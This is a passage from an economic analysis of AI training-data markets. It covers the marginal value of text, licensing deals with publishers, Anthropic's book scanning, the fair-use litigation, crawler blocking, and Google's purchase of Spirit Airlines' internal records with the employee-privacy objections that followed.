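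Text is also non-rival: one developer's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Once a document exists, its owner can sell access to a second buyer at almost no cost, so competition among owners of similar archives could push prices very low. An owner can resist this pressure by selling to only one developer. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals for reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where models practise graded tasks, cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones. That premium is about what a seller would lose by turning away three or four other customers.

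Buyers have trouble judging the quality of a dataset before they buy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this a paradox of verification, because a developer can't tell whether a dataset is good without examining it, and once it has examined the files it could have copied them. Sellers of good data then struggle to get a better price than sellers of bad data. Jia and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which a buyer trains small models on a sample and extrapolates the benefit of the full set, but they say nobody yet knows how well such estimates carry over to complex tasks.

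The option of repeating text sets a more exact limit on the price of fresh text. In the example, each million tokens of training takes $33 of compute, whether the text is new or repeated. If a repeated token is worth 0.80 of a fresh one, the developer can match a million fresh tokens by training on 1.25 million repeated ones, which costs about $8 more. It should therefore pay no more than about $8 for the fresh text, even though adding it saves $33. The table applies this calculation to the 2023 formula for the value of repeats.

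| Pass through the existing text | Value of a repeat, relative to fresh text | Most worth paying for a million fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.97 | $1 |
| 5th | 0.80 | $8 |
| 8th | 0.66 | $17 |
| 16th | 0.39 | $33 |

By the sixteenth pass, repetition would cost an extra $52, so the $33 saving limits the price instead. Repeats probably lose value sooner for a model with only two or three tokens per parameter, so it would reach that point in fewer passes. Rewriting and better training methods lower the price ceiling in the same way. These substitutes add little new coverage, so they lower the price of general prose the most.

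### How much supply a higher price brings out

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by one per cent. If compute and spending on it both grow fourfold a year, a developer needs to double its text each year to stay at the same r. The value per token, (r − 1) times the budget divided by the number of tokens, then doubles as well. Supply keeps up if doubling the price doubles the supply of text, which is an elasticity of one. If falling chip prices mean that spending grows only threefold while compute grows fourfold, the value per token rises by half, and the elasticity has to be about 1.7. If the elasticity is lower than required, r rises and the shortage gets worse.

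The three possible responses differ a great deal. The elasticities in this table are judgements and not measurements.

| Response | Typical delay | Likely elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing existing text | Months, mostly for negotiation | High once an offer covers the owner's costs and risks, then close to zero when the archive is sold |
| Converting books, recordings or files into text | Months to a few years | Low until the price covers the cost of conversion, then well above one while material lasts |
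| Creating general prose | Years | Close to zero at any likely price |
| Creating expert data | Weeks to months | Perhaps above one, limited by quality control |

**Releasing existing text** is the quickest response because the owner has already paid to produce it. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about Chinese data companies, describes a founder whose application had collected a large amount of user data. When he asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend told him to stop making products and sell the data. His company was already profitable, but he was tempted by the prices developers were offering. However, each archive can be released only once, so further price rises can't increase the supply from it.

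Higher value can also reduce the free supply, because owners who think their text is worth money have a reason to block crawlers and put pages behind logins. Kandpal and Raffel note that the owners of a growing number of sites ask AI companies not to crawl them, and that the companies' crawlers reportedly often visit anyway. A licensed archive adds to the supply only if it contains text that the developer couldn't already get.

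Scanning a shelf of books or transcribing a recording costs about the same whatever the text is worth. Once the price of text passes that cost, a great deal of material becomes worth converting at about the same time. The new supply takes time to arrive because people must find the material, settle who owns it and correct errors.

The price of ordinary training text hardly affects how much people write, because each author earns so little from it. At $33 per million tokens, a 1,000-word article earns 4 cents and a 100,000-word novel about $4. Even if ten developers each paid that rate, the novel would earn $42, which is too little to persuade anyone to write one. Licences can pay far more (Microsoft paid $5,000 each for HarperCollins titles), but people write mostly for readers, employers or reputation, so training income would have to be large to change how much they produce.

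Those other motives may weaken as people turn to chatbots. Dai and colleagues cite several studies finding that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. They also cite a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced visits to the publishers whose pages they summarised. A forecast based on text growing by a fixed few per cent a year leaves out this effect.

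### The case that creators are underpaid

Several groups of researchers argue that the market underpays the people who write training text. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. For most of the models, this was 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. By their estimates, the training set would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and more than the full year's revenue at three.

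These figures don't predict a market price. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, replacing 30 trillion tokens would cost about $51 billion, while at the marginal value of $33 per million tokens the same text would be worth $1 billion. No developer would pay the higher sum for text it could get another way, and Kandpal and Raffel present their estimate as a claim about what writers deserve. But the marginal value is biased too, because it measures what a developer loses without the last one per cent of its text. If every owner withheld text together, the developer would lose the whole model, so writers who bargain as a group could justify a much higher price than any of them could alone.

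They acknowledge the opposing view that a model learns from text as a person does. On that view, a programmer who earns a promotion using what she learned from a blog post owes the blogger nothing. They also consider the risk that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train models. For developers with smaller budgets, they suggest research on "price-optimal" training, which would divide a fixed sum between text and compute. By the derivation above, a developer that buys all its text at one price should keep buying until it spends (r − 1) times as much on text as on compute.

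In recorded deals, little of the money reaches authors. Jia and colleagues found dollar amounts for only 16 of their 73 deals, which totaled at least $677 million. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and the amount they received is public for only one, at $2,500. Of the 24 large deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the original creators and the other 17 paid intermediaries such as publishers and platforms.

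Dai and colleagues add a theory of why strong copyright might not solve the problem. In their model, an AI company sets its offers first and creators then decide how much effort to put in. A dominant buyer profits by offering less than the work is worth, even though lower offers get it worse work. In the textbook case of a single buyer that has to offer everyone the same price, the buyer pays e/(1 + e) of the text's value, where e is the elasticity of supply. Text worth $33 fetches $11 if the elasticity is 0.5 and $22 if it is 2, so underpayment is worst where supply responds least to price. Underpaying the owner of an old archive may be unfair, but it doesn't shrink the archive, whereas underpaying for new work reduces how much of it is produced.

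Dai and colleagues' model also has an "originality penalty". Scarcity would normally earn a premium, but an AI company prefers representative data, so its payments fall furthest below the efficient level for the most original creators. In the model, people also rely more on language models for writing as those models improve. Their work becomes more alike, and language models trained on it get worse even though fresh human text keeps arriving. Both results are deduced from assumptions, and the paper doesn't estimate the size of either effect. For work that developers commission directly, the evidence so far runs against the originality penalty, since rare expertise earns the highest rates.

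Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and divides the money by contribution. *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, by contrast, finds that data brokers distort creators' incentives and reduce efficiency. The papers may disagree because they make different assumptions about the intermediary. Dai and colleagues assume it has full information and no conflict of interest with the creators, so they call it a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

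Low pay can also drive away skilled workers. In Wharton Human-AI Research's *AI Horizons*, Beibei Li of Carnegie Mellon University says that many data labellers earn about $2 an hour, and that buyers then can't find good data even when they have money. In her team's simulation of a market that priced each dataset by how much it improved a model, workers earned more and buyers got better data. Competition has already raised pay at the top of the market, where attorneys can earn $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

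### Will spending on data reach $100 billion a year?

depue makes the boldest forecast of a supply response, expecting AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He describes the public internet as a one-time subsidy that developers have nearly used up, and says they are also running out of hard mathematics and coding tasks with answers a computer can check. In his view, better training methods might reduce the need for data, but progress on them is slow and unpredictable, and no method can learn a company's undocumented procedures from text that doesn't contain them. He therefore thinks developers will have to license private data or pay experts to make new data, and that they should invest as much in data as in compute. He estimates current spending on outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year and considers a more than tenfold rise by 2030 quite reasonable.

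Tenfold growth would give $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion in four years would require growth of about 94 per cent a year, and some suppliers are growing about that fast. He mentions a rumour that Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts, has $2 billion in revenue. A Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*) supports that figure as an annualised rate for June 2026. Mercor's actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, and it pays about two-thirds of that to its contractors.

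Data can cost more than the compute for a training run, but it is still cheap relative to AI companies' whole research budgets. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that the main data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models. It also describes a small project that spent $360 on compute and, at an assumed $100 per example, $60,000 on data. The six-model figure covers only the final training runs, which are a small part of what AI companies spend on research compute. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments, while OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 was around $19 billion.

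OpenAI's plans are the strongest evidence against the forecast. ForkLog reports that the company planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. If OpenAI accounts for about a seventh of the market ($1 billion out of $7 billion), its plan implies total spending of about $56 billion in 2030. This estimate is loose because the $1 billion and $7 billion figures are a year apart. OpenAI may also have raised its plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company now expects training costs to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. Yet spending $8 billion a year on data for five years would come to only 9 per cent of that, far from equal spending on data and compute.

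One reader of the essay pointed out that a fruit fly learns to avoid an odour after a single shock, so current models may need so much data because of a design flaw that researchers can fix. Another doubted that large companies will sell their most valuable records, because doing so would give away their advantage to competitors, and scarcity strengthens their reasons to refuse. The same reader suggested that models could learn on the job inside a customer's systems, in which case private knowledge would improve the customer's copy and the developer would never buy it. Depue answered the first objection well by saying that no method can learn what was never recorded. This doesn't answer the other two, because learning on the job provides the missing knowledge without a sale.

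Supply may also be hard to expand at the necessary quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers who buy data have begun to calculate the return on each purchase, train models with and without a dataset to measure its effect, and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorderly.

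Even if the forecast is right, the spending would add little to the quantity of text available. If two-thirds of $100 billion went to experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for 667 million hours, the full-time work of about 330,000 people. If they did nothing but type, they would produce 2 trillion tokens a year, compared with roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text on the web. Spending on that scale makes sense only if developers are buying quality and coverage.

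## Buying published text: licences, scanned books and transcripts

Many of the deals AI companies have signed with publishers since 2023 probably added little to the supply of training text, because they cover articles and posts that crawlers had already copied. Converting the deals' prices into dollars per million tokens helps show what the companies paid for.

### Converting a deal to a price per token

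The conversion is a single division:

price per million tokens = total payment ÷ millions of tokens

A book licence is the easiest case because the length of a book is known. Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024) describes a letter offering $2,500 per chosen book for up to three years of training. This seems to be only the author's share. Microsoft, later named as the buyer, paid $5,000 a title, so author and publisher apparently split the fee equally. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens:

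$5,000 ÷ 0.125 = $40,000 per million tokens

That is about 1,200 times the $33 that ordinary text was worth in the earlier example of a billion-dollar training run, and eight times the cost of paying someone to type new prose. HarperCollins offered only selected older non-fiction, and authors could refuse, as the writer Daniel Kibblesmith did.

The forecaster has to assume a size for a news archive. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and many Australian papers, sold OpenAI five years of access for a reported $250 million. If this covers 20 million articles of 800 words each, including those published during the contract, OpenAI gets 16 billion words, or 20 billion tokens, at $12,500 per million tokens. The size is a guess, but no realistic size would bring the price down to $33 per million. That would take 7.6 trillion tokens, or 7.6 billion articles.

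Forum posts are much cheaper. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year. If Reddit's archive has 20 billion posts and comments averaging 50 tokens each, it would hold a trillion tokens, and a three-year contract would cost about $180 per million tokens.

| Text | Payment | Assumed tokens | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book | $5,000 | 125,000 | 40,000 |
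| News Corp archive and new articles | $250 million | 20 billion | 12,500 |
| Reddit archive | $180 million | 1 trillion | 180 |

Only the Reddit price is close to the value of ordinary text. Buyers paying the HarperCollins and News Corp rates must be paying for something besides volume, such as quality, fresh articles, the right to show them to users, or protection from a lawsuit.

### The main deals

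The sums below come from Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by a public-relations trade site, and from the business news site Quartz. Most are figures from press reports that the companies have not confirmed.

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
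| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years |
| Wiley (academic publisher) | Undisclosed | 2024 | $23 million, then $21 million in a second deal |
| Taylor & Francis (academic publisher) | Microsoft | 2024 | $10 million for initial access |
| New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 to $25 million a year |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
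| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year |

Only about one in five deals on Everything-PR's list has a published sum, and the largest sellers are the most likely to make news, so an average of the known figures would overstate what a typical publisher receives. Many deals also never become public. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from Rob Kelly's newsletter Media and the Machine, counts 91 public deals and reports a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for each public one.

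### Are prices rising?

Quartz says they are. The best test is a seller that has sold much the same text twice. News Corp gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to $50 million a year from Meta, which signed nearly two years later. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the first deal let OpenAI display current and archived articles to users and use them to improve its products. Meta's deal also covers new and archived articles, for use in its chatbot and in training. Wiley's second deal was slightly smaller than its first, though the two may have covered different books.

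By the last section's calculation, the value of text to a developer that was short of it could double every year, so it could more than triple between News Corp's two deals. A flat price is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, although it doesn't prove that text was plentiful, since free copies and fear of lawsuits also affect fees.

Reddit has the best claim to a higher price. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told investors in July 2025 that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals", and the company wants fees that rise as its posts become more valuable to AI answers. A year later, *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (International Business Times, 2026) covered reports that Reddit would not extend its training deal with Google. At the end of that month, Reddit announced no new agreements, and its shares fell 21 per cent in a day, their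 worst fall ever (*Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). Executives said talks were continuing.

At its third-quarter rate, Reddit earns at most about $190 million a year from licensing data. *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives total revenue of $895 million for the quarter, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) gives advertising revenue of $847 million. Licensing revenue is part of the remaining $48 million, which is about 5 per cent of the total. Until Reddit signs a new contract, its demands show only the price it hopes to get.

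Recent Indian newspaper deals and estimates of total market size are common but misleading evidence of how prices are changing. The Indian deals are small because the sellers are smaller. Market estimates measure spending, which can grow through more deals at the same price. These estimates are also unreliable. One that Quartz cites puts the whole market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, while another puts the licensing segment alone at $4.8 billion.

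### Payment for live access

The type of deal AI companies sign has changed more clearly than the price. Under a live-access deal, an AI product looks up a publisher's current articles when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. Kelly counted 2 deals for live access or attribution out of 12 in 2023 and 11 out of 28 in 2024, and he projected 34 out of 36 for 2026. By September he had logged 99 deals, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes training as fading from these deals.

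Live access to new articles does little to relieve a shortage of pretraining text. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day, each of 1,000 tokens, would produce 73 million tokens a year, or about 0.0002% of a 30-trillion-token training set. If Amazon wanted the *New York Times* only for its new articles, and the paper published at this rate, Amazon would be paying about $300,000 per million tokens. That price makes sense only if Amazon is paying for up-to-date and reliable answers. Forecasters should therefore leave most of the recent deals out of estimates of training supply, however large the sums.

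Fees for live access increasingly depend on use. Amazon pays the British publisher Reach this way, and the search company ProRata gives publishers half its revenue. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to pricing live access separately from training. It argues that a chatbot can summarise an article well only because its developer trained it on earlier articles, so charging only for the lookup leaves publishers unpaid for the training.

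That is a reasonable argument about what publishers deserve, but it is less useful for predicting prices. A developer that already has a copy of an archive has little reason to pay for it unless a court orders it to. Karen Rønde, who heads the body that negotiates for nearly all Danish news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for doing so. Her organisation has sued OpenAI.

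### Scanning books

Anthropic found a much cheaper way to get books than licensing them. In early 2024 it began Project Panama, which an internal document called an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world". *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the *Washington Post*'s account, which draws on court filings. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying millions of books, cutting off their spines and scanning the pages. It then sent the paper for recycling (Euronews, 2026).

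If the company spent $40 million on 2 million books, each book cost $20, or $160 per million tokens. If it spent $90 million, the price would be $360 per million tokens, still less than a hundredth of the HarperCollins rate. At $160 per million tokens, scanned books are worth buying if their tokens are about five times as useful as ordinary web text, which is plausible for well-edited non-fiction.

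The volume of text from scanned books is modest. In a proposal quoted in Lit Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know that they were destroying millions*, Anthropic asked scanning companies for 500,000 to 2 million books over six months. Those books would yield between 63 and 250 billion tokens, at most 0.25 per cent of the roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the web.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, some of the books Anthropic bought duplicated ones among the millions it had earlier downloaded from pirate sites. For these duplicates, the company paid for a lawful copy of text it already had.

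Scanning could supply more text. If 100 million different titles exist, they hold about 12.5 trillion tokens and would cost $2 billion at $20 each. But the last titles bought would cost far more than the first. A Dutch dealer in old and rare books, who received an unexplained bulk order by email, told Fortune (2026) that his books are expensive and that he doesn't trade in bulk. The email didn't mention AI, so it is poor evidence of who was buying, but his reply does show that some titles can't be bought cheaply in bulk.

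### PDFs and recorded speech

PDFs have yielded much more text than book scanning, including the trillions of tokens that Alibaba extracted for Qwen3. Two trillion tokens is about as much text as 170 million scientific papers.

This text came from documents that already existed as files, so no publisher had to release anything. Extracting it became worth the computation once the methods were good enough and text was valuable enough.

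Speech can be converted into text in the same way. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or about 11,000 tokens. A million hours would provide only about 11 billion tokens, equivalent to the text of fewer than 100,000 books. A trillion tokens would take about 90 million hours.

The world has far more video than that. The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues works out to 12.5 billion hours at their rate of 30 tokens a second. If a tenth of it contains clear speech that isn't a copy of something else, transcripts would add about 14 trillion tokens, a little more than all the world's books. That tenth is a guess, and developers rarely publish how much they transcribe, so a forecaster should count transcripts as potential supply. Transcripts may be more useful for the topics they cover than for the amount of text they add. A recorded repair or lecture can include steps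 that nobody wrote down, although a transcript leaves out anything the speaker showed without describing it.

### How the law sets the price

A book's price as training data depends heavily on what developers may do without permission, which American courts have only partly settled. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. He also found, for separate reasons, that scanning print books it had bought was fair use, Publishers Weekly reports. If other courts agree, publishers can't expect developers to pay much more than the cost of buying and scanning a copy, about $20 on the assumptions above.

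While the law is unsettled, a licence fee is partly insurance. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A developer that feared having to pay the maximum would gain by paying $5,000 for a licence instead of $20 for a scanned book if it thought its chance of losing in court was more than about 3 per cent. Microsoft made its offer to HarperCollins authors seven months before Alsup's ruling, so a fee far above the cost of scanning may have been prudent then.

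The largest payment so far was for pirated books. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion after Alsup ruled against its use of pirate sites. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them.

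A payment of $3,000 for 125,000 tokens works out to $24,000 per million, but this figure isn't comparable to the licence prices, because the money compensates owners for past copying and brings no new text into training. The amount reflects the damages that Anthropic risked at trial. The payment affects future prices indirectly by making piracy expensive, which makes licensing and scanning more attractive.

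More recent rulings have helped copyright owners, though it is unclear how much. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. It was the first American appeals ruling on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross used the summaries to build a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its search engine did not generate text.

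The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) that the ruling threatens AI companies more widely. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon. If judges extend that reasoning to generative AI, copyright owners whose work competes with a chatbot's answers, such as news and reference publishers, will probably gain the most.

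*U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the Anthropic ruling and the parallel one for Meta turned on the facts before each court. Whether AI training is fair use was still an open question on 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Many publishers sell to one AI company and sue another. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, has said that the company will try to make AI companies pay, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo dropped its lawsuit against OpenAI when the two signed a commercial deal in May 2026.

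A government could also set the price. Brookings describes a study for the European Parliament that recommends compulsory licences with royalties fixed by a regulator, partly because voluntary deals cover only some publishers and so produce biased datasets. Developers would then have to pay for text they now copy for free, but they could also gain access to archives whose owners are too small to attract a licensing offer.

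### Blocking crawlers

Owners have also withdrawn text because it has become more valuable. The mildest method is a robots.txt file, in which a website lists the bots it accepts. The file is only a request, and bots can ignore it. In May 2026 Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, began refusing all bots except an approved list of more than 60, to get AI companies to negotiate.

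Technical barriers are harder to evade. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and opened a marketplace where sites can charge crawlers for each visit. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit planned to test a version of its site that only logged-in users can read, starting in the last quarter of 2026. Reddit is among the largest collections of informal writing on the open web, so requiring a login could remove more text from the supply than most licences add.

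The price of training text is only one reason sites restrict access. Reddit also wants to protect user engagement and improve its advertising. Many publishers block crawlers because AI answers reduce their visitors, and would do so even if nobody wanted their archives for training. A forecast based only on licence fees would therefore overestimate how many sites will reopen once they are paid.

Some blocked sites would sell their text if selling were easier. Blocking a crawler doesn't tell its operator what the site would charge, so a group called Really Simple Licensing has created a standard that lets sites state their terms in a form bots can read. The group also plans to sell a single licence covering all its members. When the Reuters Institute described it, it had about 1,500 members, but the joint licence was not yet active. Without such a licence, signing up small sites costs more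 than their text is worth. At $33 per million tokens, a local paper with a million articles of 1,000 tokens each has $33,000 of text, which would barely cover the legal fees.

If a site blocks crawlers, a developer that copied it in 2024 still has everything published there until then, unless a court orders it to delete the copy. Blocking stops developers from collecting new writing, and those that never made a copy can't collect the older writing either. This favours established developers and gives newcomers a stronger reason to buy text.

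### How much text all this added

The totals below are deliberately generous.

| Source | Assumption | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| News licences | All 48 news deals in Kelly's count, each as large as News Corp's | 960 billion |
| Reddit | The whole archive | 1 trillion |
| Wiley and Taylor & Francis | 10 million papers of 12,000 tokens | 120 billion |
| Anthropic's scanned books | 2 million books | 250 billion |
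| PDFs | The least that "trillions" can mean | 2 trillion |
| **Total** | | **4.3 trillion** |

The total is about 4 per cent of the usable web. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, this would delay the point at which training text runs out by about three weeks. The total includes news and forum posts that crawlers could already read, and no single developer has all of it. Only the academic papers and scanned books are likely to include much text that the web lacked, and together they equal 0.4 per cent of the usable web.

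Private deals are the largest unknown. If there are 50 to 100 for each of the 91 public deals, and each private deal supplies a billion tokens, they would add another 5 to 9 trillion tokens. That would extend the delay to about eight weeks at most.

Websites could cancel these gains by blocking crawlers. If the web's usable text grows by 5 per cent a year, that adds about 5 trillion tokens annually. If sites that produce half of the new text blocked crawlers, developers would lose 2.5 trillion tokens a year, and within two years they would have lost more than everything in the table combined.

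## Buying company records and paying experts to produce data

Most of the text in licensing deals and scanned books resembles text that developers already have. Companies' internal records are different because crawlers can't reach them and they show people doing work that hardly anyone describes in public. Developers can get this kind of data by buying existing records or paying experts to produce examples to order.

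### The Spirit Airlines auction

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. Its lawyers then began selling its remaining assets to pay creditors. On 14 August, Google won an online auction for Spirit's internal data with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, which connects AI developers with experts, came second at $7.5 million. Bidding started at around $5 million and a third, unnamed bidder took part, according to ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*. Google said the data could help improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*.

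PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, went through the list of assets in the court filing. These were the main items:

| Records | Amount |
|---|---|
| Emails since 2018 | 100 million, from 80,000 accounts |
| Records from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program | 500 million |
| Items in shared and personal file storage | 37.7 million |
| Software | 30 million lines of code, with 372,585 recorded changes |
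| Requests to the IT help desk | 667,563 |
| Observations of competitors' fares | 7.25 billion |
| Employee records since 1986 | 175,658 people |

The sale also covered invoices, maintenance records, board presentations and contracts showing each round of lawyers' edits. It left out 97.5 million customer profiles, 31 million recorded calls and 16 million customer chats.

In earlier bankruptcies, the customer list was often the valuable part. For example, Barnes & Noble bought the customer list and trademarks of the bookseller Borders for $13.9 million in 2011 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consumer privacy ombudsman*). Spirit's bidders competed for the staff's emails and chats instead, and Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list separately to travel and hospitality companies.

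According to Airways Magazine, Mercor offered as much as Google, $10 million, on condition that it could remove the personal information with its own tools. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's bid, which left that job to a third party. Without the condition, Mercor bid $7.5 million, which suggests that doing the work itself was worth about $2.5 million to Mercor.

A few days later Micro1, another training-data company, offered $12.5 million. Its chief executive called Google's bid "actually quite low" for an airline with decades of history, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s attempt to buy Spirit Airlines’ data might come unstuck* (2026). A law professor quoted in the same article expected the court to refuse the offer, since Micro1 could have bid in the auction. The offer is a poor measure of how much Google underpaid, because it listed about 16 million customer chats that Google's deal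 excluded, according to The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records*. The most Google would have paid is unknown, because the winner of an auction only has to outbid the runner-up.

### Converting the price to dollars per million tokens

The filing gives the number of messages and files but not their length, so converting them to tokens requires assumptions. The largest uncertainty is duplication. An email to ten colleagues can appear in ten mailboxes, and replies often repeat the whole conversation. Stored files include images, folders and old versions. For chats, the low estimate uses 7 tokens per message, about the length of a phone message in Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of private text.

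| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 10 million × 100 tokens = 1 billion | 50 million × 200 = 10 billion | 100 million × 500 = 50 billion |
| Teams records | 500 million × 7 = 3.5 billion | 500 million × 15 = 7.5 billion | 500 million × 30 = 15 billion |
| Readable, distinct files | 3.8 million × 1,000 = 3.8 billion | 9.4 million × 2,000 = 18.8 billion | 18.8 million × 4,000 = 75 billion |
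| Code | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| **Total tokens** | **8.6 billion** | **36.6 billion** | **141 billion** |
| **Price per million tokens** | **$1,160** | **$270** | **$71** |

The central price is about eight times the $33 that ordinary text was worth in the earlier example of a billion-dollar training run. It is close to the estimate for Reddit's archive ($180) and far below News Corp's ($12,500). The true price is somewhat higher than the table shows, because Google pays to remove the personal information on top of the $10 million and later agreed to exclude more records without paying less.

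The airline's databases don't belong in an estimate of training text, because rows of fares are so repetitive that a language model would learn very little from most of them. Counting them would change the estimate greatly. The four largest tables hold about 21 billion rows of transactions, fares, bookings and passengers moved to other flights. At 50 tokens a row, they would add over a trillion tokens and cut the price to $9 per million tokens.

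By the central estimate, Spirit's archive would make up about 0.1 per cent of a 30-trillion-token training set, but all companies together could supply much more. Spirit's records come to about 460,000 tokens per email account. If the world's companies hold 200 million similar accounts, their records contain about 90 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the usable web. The number of accounts is a guess, but the estimate shows that private records are scarce mainly because their owners don't sell them.

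### Removing names while keeping the links

Much of the archive's value comes from the links between its records. Suppose a storm closes an airport. Spirit's records might include the alert, the chat in which schedulers worked out who could fly, the revised crew list, the hotel invoice and a manager's email complaining about the bill. Web pages rarely show the whole sequence. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that Google could use such links to train or test tools that draw on several systems to work out how a team handled a task.

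The sale agreement therefore called for de-identification "while preserving referential integrity", PPC Land reports. For example, the contractor might replace a scheduler's name with the same code in every email, timesheet and crew list. A model could then be trained on records that link one person's work across systems without including the person's name. But the same links could help someone identify the scheduler. If the records show that a code belongs to the only night-shift supervisor at a small airport, who took leave in March and complained about a particular flight, someone could probably work out who that is. Breaking the links would make people harder to identify, but it would also make the data much less useful.

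Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, found that under the August agreement Google could also choose the contractor, would pay it, and could comment on its work, which had to be reasonably satisfactory to Google. She describes this as standard commercial drafting, but not what people usually mean by an independent audit.

Google has been more pessimistic about anonymity elsewhere. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, noted that the company had resisted sharing search data with rivals in two competition cases by arguing that truly anonymising data is nearly impossible. Search queries differ from airline emails, but small details in either can combine to identify a person.

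### The union's objection

The Association of Flight Attendants objected in August that the agreement protected customers much better than staff, even though most of the sensitive material was about staff. It did not try to stop the sale. Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, quotes its filing: "The flight attendants' interest is in confidentiality." The union's president added that Spirit still owed flight attendants accrued holiday and sick pay. Judge Sean Lane postponed his decision until 9 September to consider the objection, and the negotiations continued into November.

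American bankruptcy law explains why the first agreement neglected employees. If a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal information after promising not to pass it on, an official must first appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise the judge, unless the sale is consistent with the promise. Rijo traces the rule to Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to auction its customer database in 2000 after promising never to share it. The rule covers details that people give when they buy something for personal or household use, so it doesn't cover an employee's emails, payroll records or disciplinary file.

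The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, supported the union in court. Two of its lawyers, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), argue in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that such sales encourage employers to collect as much information about their staff as possible, in case they can sell it later. They also point out that workers couldn't enforce Google's promise not to identify them, because workers weren't parties to the contract.

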